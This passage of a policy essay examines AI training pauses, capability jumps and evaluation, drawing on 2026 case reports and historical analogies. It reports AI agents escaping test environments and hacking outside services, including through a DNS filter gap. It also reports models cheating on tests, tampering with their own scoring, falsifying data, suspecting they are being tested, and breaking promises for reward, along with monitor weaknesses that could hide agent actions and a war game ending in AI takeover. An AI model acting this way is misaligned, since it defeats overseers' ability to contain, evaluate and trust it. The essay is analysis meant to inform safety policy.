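| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tests can measure |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A pause would have given METR time to build longer tasks, but METR would not have learned from it how often Sol would cheat.

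### Models that recognise a test

A test may not show what a model will do in ordinary use, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently. In 2025, evaluators checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter people by agreeing with their political views. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that the model guessed what they were doing and asked them to be honest about it.

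In some tests, models now remark more often that they might be being tested. Apollo gave models opportunities to deceive people or sabotage work, and read their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 28 per cent of samples, while Astra did so in 41 per cent at the same effort setting and 51 per cent at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's motives either way, given how often Astra suspected a test and how little time Apollo had.

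More realistic tests can help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and the models could not reliably tell these test runs from records of real use. OpenAI takes real coding tasks from its staff's past work and has the new model continue them in a simulated workspace. Another model, asked to pick out the real record from each pair, chose Astra's simulated one 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra mentioned being tested in about 10 per cent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than Sol, which did so in 3 per cent.

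Companies could prepare tests like these during a pause, since people would still be using the old models and producing real tasks to replay. However, researchers could only check whether the tests fool existing models. A much stronger model might notice flaws that those models missed.

### A fault that grew during training

A model might behave well because it shares its developers' goals, or because it has learned to seek high scores from its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers during training. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

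The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of computer code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style the grader rewarded in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

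The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. It tested three choices of coding style and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law against one another in every pairing. To cover both directions of preference, the study retrained 36 copies of each version and ran them through 14 coding tests. On average, later versions sided more with the grader. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others.

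A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

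Researchers who tested only the early version would have found that its honesty depended slightly on what it thought the grader wanted. They could not have known that this would become the main influence on the late version, which came from the same run. If the late version had believed that honesty earned the reward, it would have broken 9 per cent of its promises, against 24 per cent for the early version, so a test of honesty could have given it the better score even though its honesty was less reliable.

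The experiment is limited because these versions had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's released models get, and because the invented documents described situations much like the promise test. But the gap also widened on a second honesty test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports. The method worked, too, on models whose habits the researchers already knew. Retraining a different model to cheat at coding tasks raised its average shift towards the grader on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

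This is a promising kind of test to prepare during a pause, because researchers could perfect the method on old models and apply it to a new one as soon as it existed. But they would have to retrain copies of the new model, which outside testers can rarely do, and results from the old models would be a poor guide to results from the new one.

### What testers infer from the previous model

When tests give unclear results, testers fall back on what they know about similar models. METR had no usable time horizon for Sol, but it concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not far beyond existing models in software and research ability. After studying GPT-5, METR judged that further small steps from that model were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was checking. In November 2025, it relied on that judgment for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which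 it found to be such a step. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the biological and chemical risk of Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5, which it had already tested.

These are sensible shortcuts when capability rises steadily, and they help explain how testers can reach any conclusion in a few days. They would not work after a jump, because there would be no similar model for comparison and the trend would no longer hold. Testers would have to work out everything from the new model itself, which would take longer than the evaluations in the table above. If they had foreseen the jump, they would know this in advance and could insist on more time. After an unforeseen jump, they might apply the shortcuts before anyone realised that the new model was unlike the last one.

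### Who can stop a model

At the end of 2026, much outside testing still depends on the developer's consent. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR says OpenAI did not change METR's conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers can also release a model without publishing any tests. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without its own system card and, as far as its authors knew, without safety tests.

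The law has begun to fill this gap. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The main American laws are state laws, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares three of them.

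| Law | In force | What it requires or allows | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | powers since August 2026 | evaluation by the Commission, fines | can keep it off the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | information only |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours, fines | information only |
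| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | information only |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). They could reveal that a company neglects its own safety plan, but they happen only once a year, so a company that released a much stronger model just after one audit could sell it for most of a year before the next. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

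The European power is the only one of these that could hold back a model after a bad test, but it may not cover the period when a jump is most dangerous. A much stronger model first runs inside the company that trained it, while staff test it or use it for research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing.

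A pause required by law would give the government more power. It would already be preventing developers from training stronger models, so it could make passing agreed tests a condition of resuming, as in the last step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. It could also control how developers used the new model internally. If the pause expired on a fixed date, developers would again be subject only to the laws in the table.

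### Building tests before the model exists

A pause is most useful for building tests when the work is slow and does not depend on the new model. OpenAI's three newest tests of biological design use unpublished results from laboratory experiments, one of which ran for 30 days. Because a model cannot have read the answers, it has to predict them. With two years' notice, biologists could produce many more such results, and METR could time people on tasks lasting weeks. A tester like Apollo could design its experiments beforehand instead of during its few days with a new model.

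A longer study could also produce better thresholds. OpenAI's warning levels for its newest biology tests are provisional and rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. People can also agree more calmly on what counts as dangerous before a company has a particular model to sell.

However, it is hard to tell whether a test works until a capable model has tried it. If every existing model scores zero, the test may be very hard or broken. OpenAI found that one of its tests of AI research skill included problems impossible to solve under the test conditions. In another OpenAI test, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of Astra worked out from a label left in the test's software that only one would, and OpenAI discovered this by reading what the models had done. Human experts can catch impossible questions beforehand,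 but they are less likely to anticipate every shortcut a stronger model will find.

Some of the most informative tests are based on misbehaviour that models have already shown. After several models had attacked real open-source software projects, UK AISI built a simulation to see whether Astra would do the same. Astra was given a difficult hacking exercise and what looked like an accidental internet connection. When the instructions did not mention the internet, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI could not tell how much the suspicion that nothing was real influenced Astra. Researchers might have thought of this test without the earlier attacks, but the attacks gave them a specific behaviour to test for. During a pause, they could observe misbehaviour only in old models.

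Tests can also become less useful during a pause. Developers will train the new model on recent text, which may include discussions of any test that researchers have published. Keeping tests secret avoids this but makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

Preparation should make testers much more effective in their first weeks with a new model than they would be after an unforeseen jump. A steady climb would prepare them better, because each model exposes faults in the tests before the next one arrives. Dividing up the first training run after the pause could recover some of that experience. Suppose the run will use 25 times as much computing power as the strongest old model, the earlier estimate for a two-year pause with full catch-up. A regulator could require the developer to stop when the run had used as much as the old model, and again at five times as much, and give testers a month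 with each snapshot. The developer would first have to put each snapshot through reinforcement learning. This would add a few months, but testers could use the two intermediate models to correct their tests before they faced the strongest one.

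## Case reports: AI training pauses in 2026 and earlier pauses elsewhere

In 2026, two leading AI developers paused some of their own training, so the arguments so far can be checked against real cases. OpenAI announced a pause in August. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Each company has since announced another pause.

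| Announced | Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks, with the largest planned run held longer |
| 31 August | Anthropic | higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | between 6 and 11 days |
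| 30 November | Anthropic | pretraining of the next model | from November to January at the earliest |

These pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. They are more useful as evidence of what developers do during a pause, and of whether preparing for one accident protects them from the next.

### OpenAI in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the models had been trying to get a high score and did not have a longer-term plan. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the hack and the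 evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

Right after the hack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided, for each kind of work, whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued.

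OpenAI used the pause to isolate risky work from the internet more thoroughly, so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

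OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the models would behave well. It set no end date and no pass mark for that evidence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, approved. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. This approach is sensible for safety, but because the pause ends when the developer is satisfied, outsiders don't know the date in advance and can't plan around it.

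The extra caution did not reach outside testers either, since Apollo Research got only three days with Astra before its release in September.

### OpenAI in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that had a search tool for looking up information tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The Chinese news site 千龙网, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

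Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. ChatGPT and the services OpenAI sells to developers kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. Penalties for escapes during that run had not prevented this one, so the company planned a new run with more measures against such behaviour. It warned that it might have to pause again.

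Before resuming training, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and restarted training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on.

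This incident is a fair but small test of whether preparation helps. OpenAI knew in August that its agents might escape and spent weeks and a lot of money trying to stop them. A month later, one escaped through a gap that nobody had closed. But the alarm worked, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. Preparation seems to have done more to limit the damage than to prevent the escape.

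Even that may be too generous, because nobody can count the escapes that a monitor misses. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that they had found earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

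### Anthropic's year

Anthropic began preparing before its own accidents. In early April, its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and that most had done so by early summer.

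Also in April, Anthropic froze its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze they found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

The accidents happened in an area this work had not covered. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and the two companies affected had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions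 on the internet in one of its own tests.

Anthropic admits that its spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had foreseen the general danger about four months ahead, but not where it would appear. This is another example of the difficulty with content, on a scale small enough for a company to survive the mistake and learn from it.

Anthropic then paused external security tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments. Most of the training resumed after Anthropic built and deployed a monitor that detects escape attempts. Some environments had to wait for human review, and others for a better version of the monitor.

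Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models did anything as bad. This suggests that during a pause, researchers can sometimes create a fault in a model they already have instead of waiting for a stronger model to show it, although they have to guess which fault to create.

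The November delay is different because no accident prompted it. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month but put it off until January at the earliest (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the trained model (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Delaying pretraining does not by itself stop a company from selling its existing models or improving them with reinforcement learning.

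Of the four pauses, this one most resembles a pause that ends in a foreseen jump. Outsiders know the earliest date the run can begin, and they can expect the finished model some months later. But the date holds only if the company keeps its word. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, and Firstpost quoted Jared Kaplan as explaining that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors carried on.

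### Waiting periods and thresholds

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Both companies have since proposed rules that would make slowing down more regular.

Amodei does not want a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that one would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He compares learning about alignment from the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are so informative that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. In the fault-removal model above, this means a high value of *p*, the share of faults that preparation removes. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz,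 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that include a speed limit on using AI to improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

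Unlike a pause before training, a wait at this point lets testers examine the model's actual abilities and behaviour, as in the second phase of Bostrom's timing model. The rule also lets the company use the model for safety research in the meantime. But fourteen days is only half the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a full evaluation and leave one to two months to fix any problems found.

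Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, which he takes to be the premise behind such measures. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build.

OpenAI would tie the stops to capability instead of the calendar. *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for a similar rule within training, requiring written evidence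 of safety before any leading reinforcement learning run continues.

OpenAI suggests using loss, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI has not set the threshold or said what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point as the proposal stands, because it cannot stop anyone until OpenAI puts a number on the threshold.

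Even a numerical threshold on loss would not show which abilities models will gain next. The journalist 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, reports that Pachocki published loss values including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to solve one hard mathematical problem after another, including some that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years, although nobody had trained the models for those problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but cannot say what they will be. At the rate METR measured for 2026, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

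A threshold still gives useful warning. If developers must stop at 0.70, everyone knows that a model just past that point may have unfamiliar abilities, and testers can prepare for it. The jump after the stop could also be smaller than after a long pause if developers pass each check before much progress builds up.

### Models the public does not have yet

The public already faces a kind of capability jump. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models that are far more powerful than those they sell and have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

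If a company released such a model, people outside the companies would see a sudden rise in capability that they had read about beforehand. The developers know far more than they would before an ordinary jump after a pause, because they have the finished models and can test them for as long as they like. If knowing what a jump will bring were enough to make it safe, their employees should be among the least worried people in the field.

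Employees can be worried about a model even when testing has worked, because testers are supposed to find unsafe models and hold them back. A company surprised by the same model might have released it. Axios doesn't say how many employees are worried, so its report is only a rough measure of opinion. But it suggests that people can learn a great deal about a dangerous model without learning how to fix it.

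In response to the report, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The escapes of July and September support Anthropic's point, since they happened during training and testing. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would spare the public a capability jump, but people outside the companies would get no experience with the models while the companies used them to build stronger ones.

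### Could anyone have seen a jump afterwards?

If overhang is real, progress should have sped up after these pauses ended, but the expected effect is small. If developers catch up fully and training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause makes the next large run 6 per cent bigger, and a six-week pause makes it 20 per cent bigger. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the gains in effective compute are 11 and 37 per cent.

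At the leading models' recent pace, six weeks of missed progress amounts to about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, too few to stand out from the usual differences between models.

OpenAI's loss record cannot settle the question either. Loss began falling faster months before the first pause, and the pauses announced in August stopped reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

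The causes of the year's fast progress are in dispute. Amodei thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Pachocki attributes the faster fall in OpenAI's loss mostly to long-running research and more computing power, and only a small part of it to AI doing research. They are describing different things at different companies, but a researcher looking for the effect of a two-week pause would first have to separate it from the effects of all these possible causes.

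The cases also lack a comparison group. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have progressed without its pauses, and the other developers differ from it in too many ways to serve as a substitute. The cases are therefore almost no help in estimating the catch-up share. Each pause also bound only the company that chose it, so competitors kept training, and the paused company could learn from them or fear them. This would be different under an international agreement.

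### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for better evidence in the history of other technologies. He used AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of technological progress and the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them recording a technology's average cost and output over time. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

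He was looking for steady growth, then a flat stretch, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The flat stretch needed an outside cause, such as a war or a law. The rapid growth had to come from an input that had kept improving, as chips would during an AI pause.

The nearest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, then stalled because of the Second World War. Apart from a new record in 1947, it did not rise significantly until 1963. Engines kept improving throughout. The armed forces developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very quickly for two years before stopping again just short of the old trend.

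Heninger thought even this was a weak parallel, because few people cared enough about the record to spend much on it. The most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother. The same reasoning suggests that AI companies, with far more money at stake, would start using new chips and methods as soon as the rules allowed it.

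Optical cables fitted the shape of the graph better, but the delay came from the technology itself, because engineers had to make three changes work together before they could move to the next generation. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while other industries became more efficient. He found no usable figures on the cost of producing it, but Americans drank less after the ban than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

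Heninger concluded that AI progress was more likely to resume at its old rate or a slower one. His reasons were that governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move to other fields while it lasts, and suppliers invest less when they lose a large customer.

His search is limited evidence because the hundreds of graphs contained only a few outside pauses, and the rest cannot show what happens after a halt. One of the few pauses he found was followed by rapid growth. The search gives good reason not to assume full catch-up, but it provides no basis for estimating how much catch-up to expect.

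A commenter proposed a case Heninger had missed. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the building of large warships, but aircraft kept improving. The United States began the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small one. The commenter counted a small carrier as 30 per cent of a large one and calculated that American carrier strength grew more than eightfold by 1945. The commenter argued that the speed of this growth surprised Japan's leaders.

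Heninger looked at figures for total naval tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. After talking to a naval historian, he decided that the figures were too unreliable to use. The historian also replied in the comments that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that it would not have had such a fleet in 1945 without the war, even if there had been no treaties.

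That objection is convincing about the size of the growth. But unlike the land speed record, this case shows how wartime urgency very quickly turned years of improvement in aircraft into military strength, and a pause on AI might also end because governments had become afraid of each other. Another commenter thought there was no need to look outside AI, since researchers have often broken records soon after new hardware let them try larger methods. That supports the idea that better chips allow fast progress, although none of those advances followed a pause.

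### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Heninger's cases concern whether a jump follows a pause. Two others are better tests of what people can do with a warning.

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Its members feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The Academy could not enforce the request, but researchers followed it.

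The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's possible danger. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

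The participants at Asilomar did not know what the new organisms would do, so they set stricter rules where they were less certain and eased them as they gained experience. A government ending an AI pause could likewise start with tight limits on how developers may use the first new model and relax them as test results come in.

The comparison also fails because the pause lasted only about seven months and stopped small, cheap experiments. Nothing built up during it that would have made the first experiment afterwards vastly more powerful than the last one before, so although people restarted research carefully, they didn't have to cope with a capability jump. The danger also turned out to be small, so the rules may have had little to do with the good outcome.

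Containment was also easier because a weakened bacterium does not try to escape, whereas OpenAI's agent tried several routes before it found the gap in the DNS filter. Most American researchers depended on government grants, which gave officials a simple way to enforce the guidelines, but AI companies pay for their own research.

### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits. On 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900, so a bank could calculate a century of negative interest or a hospital could get a patient's age wrong. People knew the date of the danger decades ahead, and programmers knew exactly what the fault was.

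Engineers could also rehearse the date change. In 1998, they could set a computer's clock forward to the last minute of 1999, let it run and see what broke. Some faults appeared early without any rehearsal, as when shops' payment terminals rejected cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide on repairs, by common estimates, and there were few serious failures when the date arrived.

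Some faults still got through, even though people knew what the problem was and when it would occur, and had years to prepare. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and over several months more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Staff did not notice until well into the year.

It is hard to say how much the repairs achieved because, as with recombinant DNA, a disaster that does not happen leaves little evidence of what prevented it. Italy and some other countries started late and spent far less, yet they also had few serious problems. The danger may have been smaller than experts had feared, or those countries may have benefited from repairs that software companies made for all their customers.

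If the Y2K repairs did matter, the case strongly supports foresight, but under conditions that an AI pause would not reproduce. Engineers could set a clock forward to see how a system would behave in 2000, whereas AI developers have no equivalent test for a model two years more advanced. The date fault was the same in 1998 as in 2000, so a repair that passed its test would normally hold on the day, while a fix that works on an old AI model may fail on a new one. The fault also behaved the same way in testing as in use, which may not be true of an AI model. A bank that spent longer on repairs did not risk losing its market to a competitor that skipped them, because the competitor's own systems would have failed on the same morning.

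## Policy analysis and scenarios: would the date hold, and would rivals race?

The Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000 was fixed, but the end of an AI pause is a political decision that a government, a court or a rival can change. Testers preparing for a date two years away will have little ready if the pause ends after nine months. If the date holds, countries and companies that distrust each other may race to be ready for it, or start early.

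### How a pause could end suddenly

In 2023, Stein-Perlman wrote that a ceiling on training compute disappearing suddenly was "plausible but far from inevitable". The table lists the ways a ceiling could end, as given in the AI Impacts article on overhang, and adds a rough judgement of how much warning each would give.

| How the pause ends | Who knows the date |
|---|---|
| It expires and nobody renews it | everyone, years ahead |
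| Developers meet a condition in the law | those who measure the condition, perhaps months ahead |
| A government repeals it | everyone knows when the next election is, but not who will win |
| A court strikes it down | everyone knows roughly when to expect a ruling, but not what it will be |
| A government takes fright at a rival | nobody, until it happens |
| Developers evade it | only the evaders |

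Testers could prepare for an election or court ruling that might end the pause, but it is harder to raise money for a jump that may not happen. Evasion is the worst case because only the evaders know when they will train a stronger model. Everyone else faces an unforeseen jump, even if they knew how many chips existed.

A pause in only one country is especially likely to end because of alarm about a rival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. If so, a two-year American pause would come under heavy pressure about eighteen months before it was due to end. A pause that bound only the United States and China might last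 a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

Arms control agreements have often failed to last until their official dates. Alexander mentions two in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included limits meant to last ten years or more, but the United States left it in 2018 under a new president. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a fixed end date that the two countries postponed by five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Politics outside the agreements disrupted both of them, in ways that experts on the technology could hardly have forecast.

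### Would governments extend the pause?

Belrose doubts that governments would follow a careful schedule for lifting a pause. Barnett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same danger. If everyone expects a large jump when the pause ends, people may be afraid to end it, and might extend it repeatedly or lift it very slowly. Barnett also points out that nobody knows how to prove a new AI model safe, since it might hide its aims, so a government that insisted on proof could wait for decades.

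Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its plan to keep its nuclear power stations running for longer. The suspension was supposed to last three months, but it turned into a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. That year, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that AI would be restricted with no fixed end date and that the restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

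Slow lifting would make the jump smaller, so Barnett's prediction is partly good news. Extending the pause is riskier, because it could make the jump larger and leave its date unknown. With fivefold growth a year and full catch-up, every extra year makes the first run after the pause five times larger. People also have less reason to finish preparing for a date that has already moved once. And if governments always renew the pause, it can end only in one of the less predictable ways.

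Belrose and Barnett could both be right if a cautious government extends the pause for years and its successor suddenly ends it. Something like this has happened in war games run by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team there wrote Plan A, described the games in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. About ten of the roughly 100 games the project had run began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, but some still ended badly.

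In one of them, the two countries limited the computing power used for AI development without being able to see what companies did with it. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with the AI systems, and safety research made little progress over several years. Then a new administration took office and lifted the limit. Developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalled something like this happening roughly twice.

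The games show what informed players find believable, but not how likely it is. Still, this one illustrates a problem with relying on a pause for time to prepare. The players had years, but the way they had designed the pause kept them from using the time well.

### Why a known date could start a race

If everyone expects the pause to end on time, each rival has a reason to buy chips, hire staff and plan its first training run beforehand, so that it can start at full speed when the pause ends. The leading developer may feel the most pressure, because its lead will have shrunk.

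Each rival also gains by starting early. Since the largest training runs take months, a developer that secretly starts three months before the date will have its new model almost ready when the others begin. Kokotajlo does not think even a six-month lead matters very much while AI progresses at an ordinary pace. A lead matters far more if AI can do most AI research, because the leader's new model can then help build the next one. Forethought estimates that the chips and algorithms accumulated under Plan A could let one project reach superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared that a rival would do this would be tempted to do it first. A larger overhang therefore increases both the size of the jump and the value of starting early.

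The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s ended in a race of this kind, and governments used much of the two years' warning to get ahead. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, so everyone knew that the limits on battleships would lapse at the end of 1936. Japan used the time to design the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty lapsed. France had already begun the *Richelieu* in October 1935, which took it over its treaty allowance.

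### A worked example

Game theory gives a reason to expect cheating well before the date. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to a two-year pause, which we divide into eight quarters. In each quarter, each country either keeps to the pause or secretly trains stronger AI. The table shows invented payoffs for one quarter, with A's points first.

| | B keeps to the pause | B trains secretly |
|---|---|---|
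| **A keeps to the pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A trains secretly** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the last quarter, if B keeps to the pause, A gets 5 points by training and 3 by waiting. If B trains, A gets 1 point by training and nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by training whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both train.

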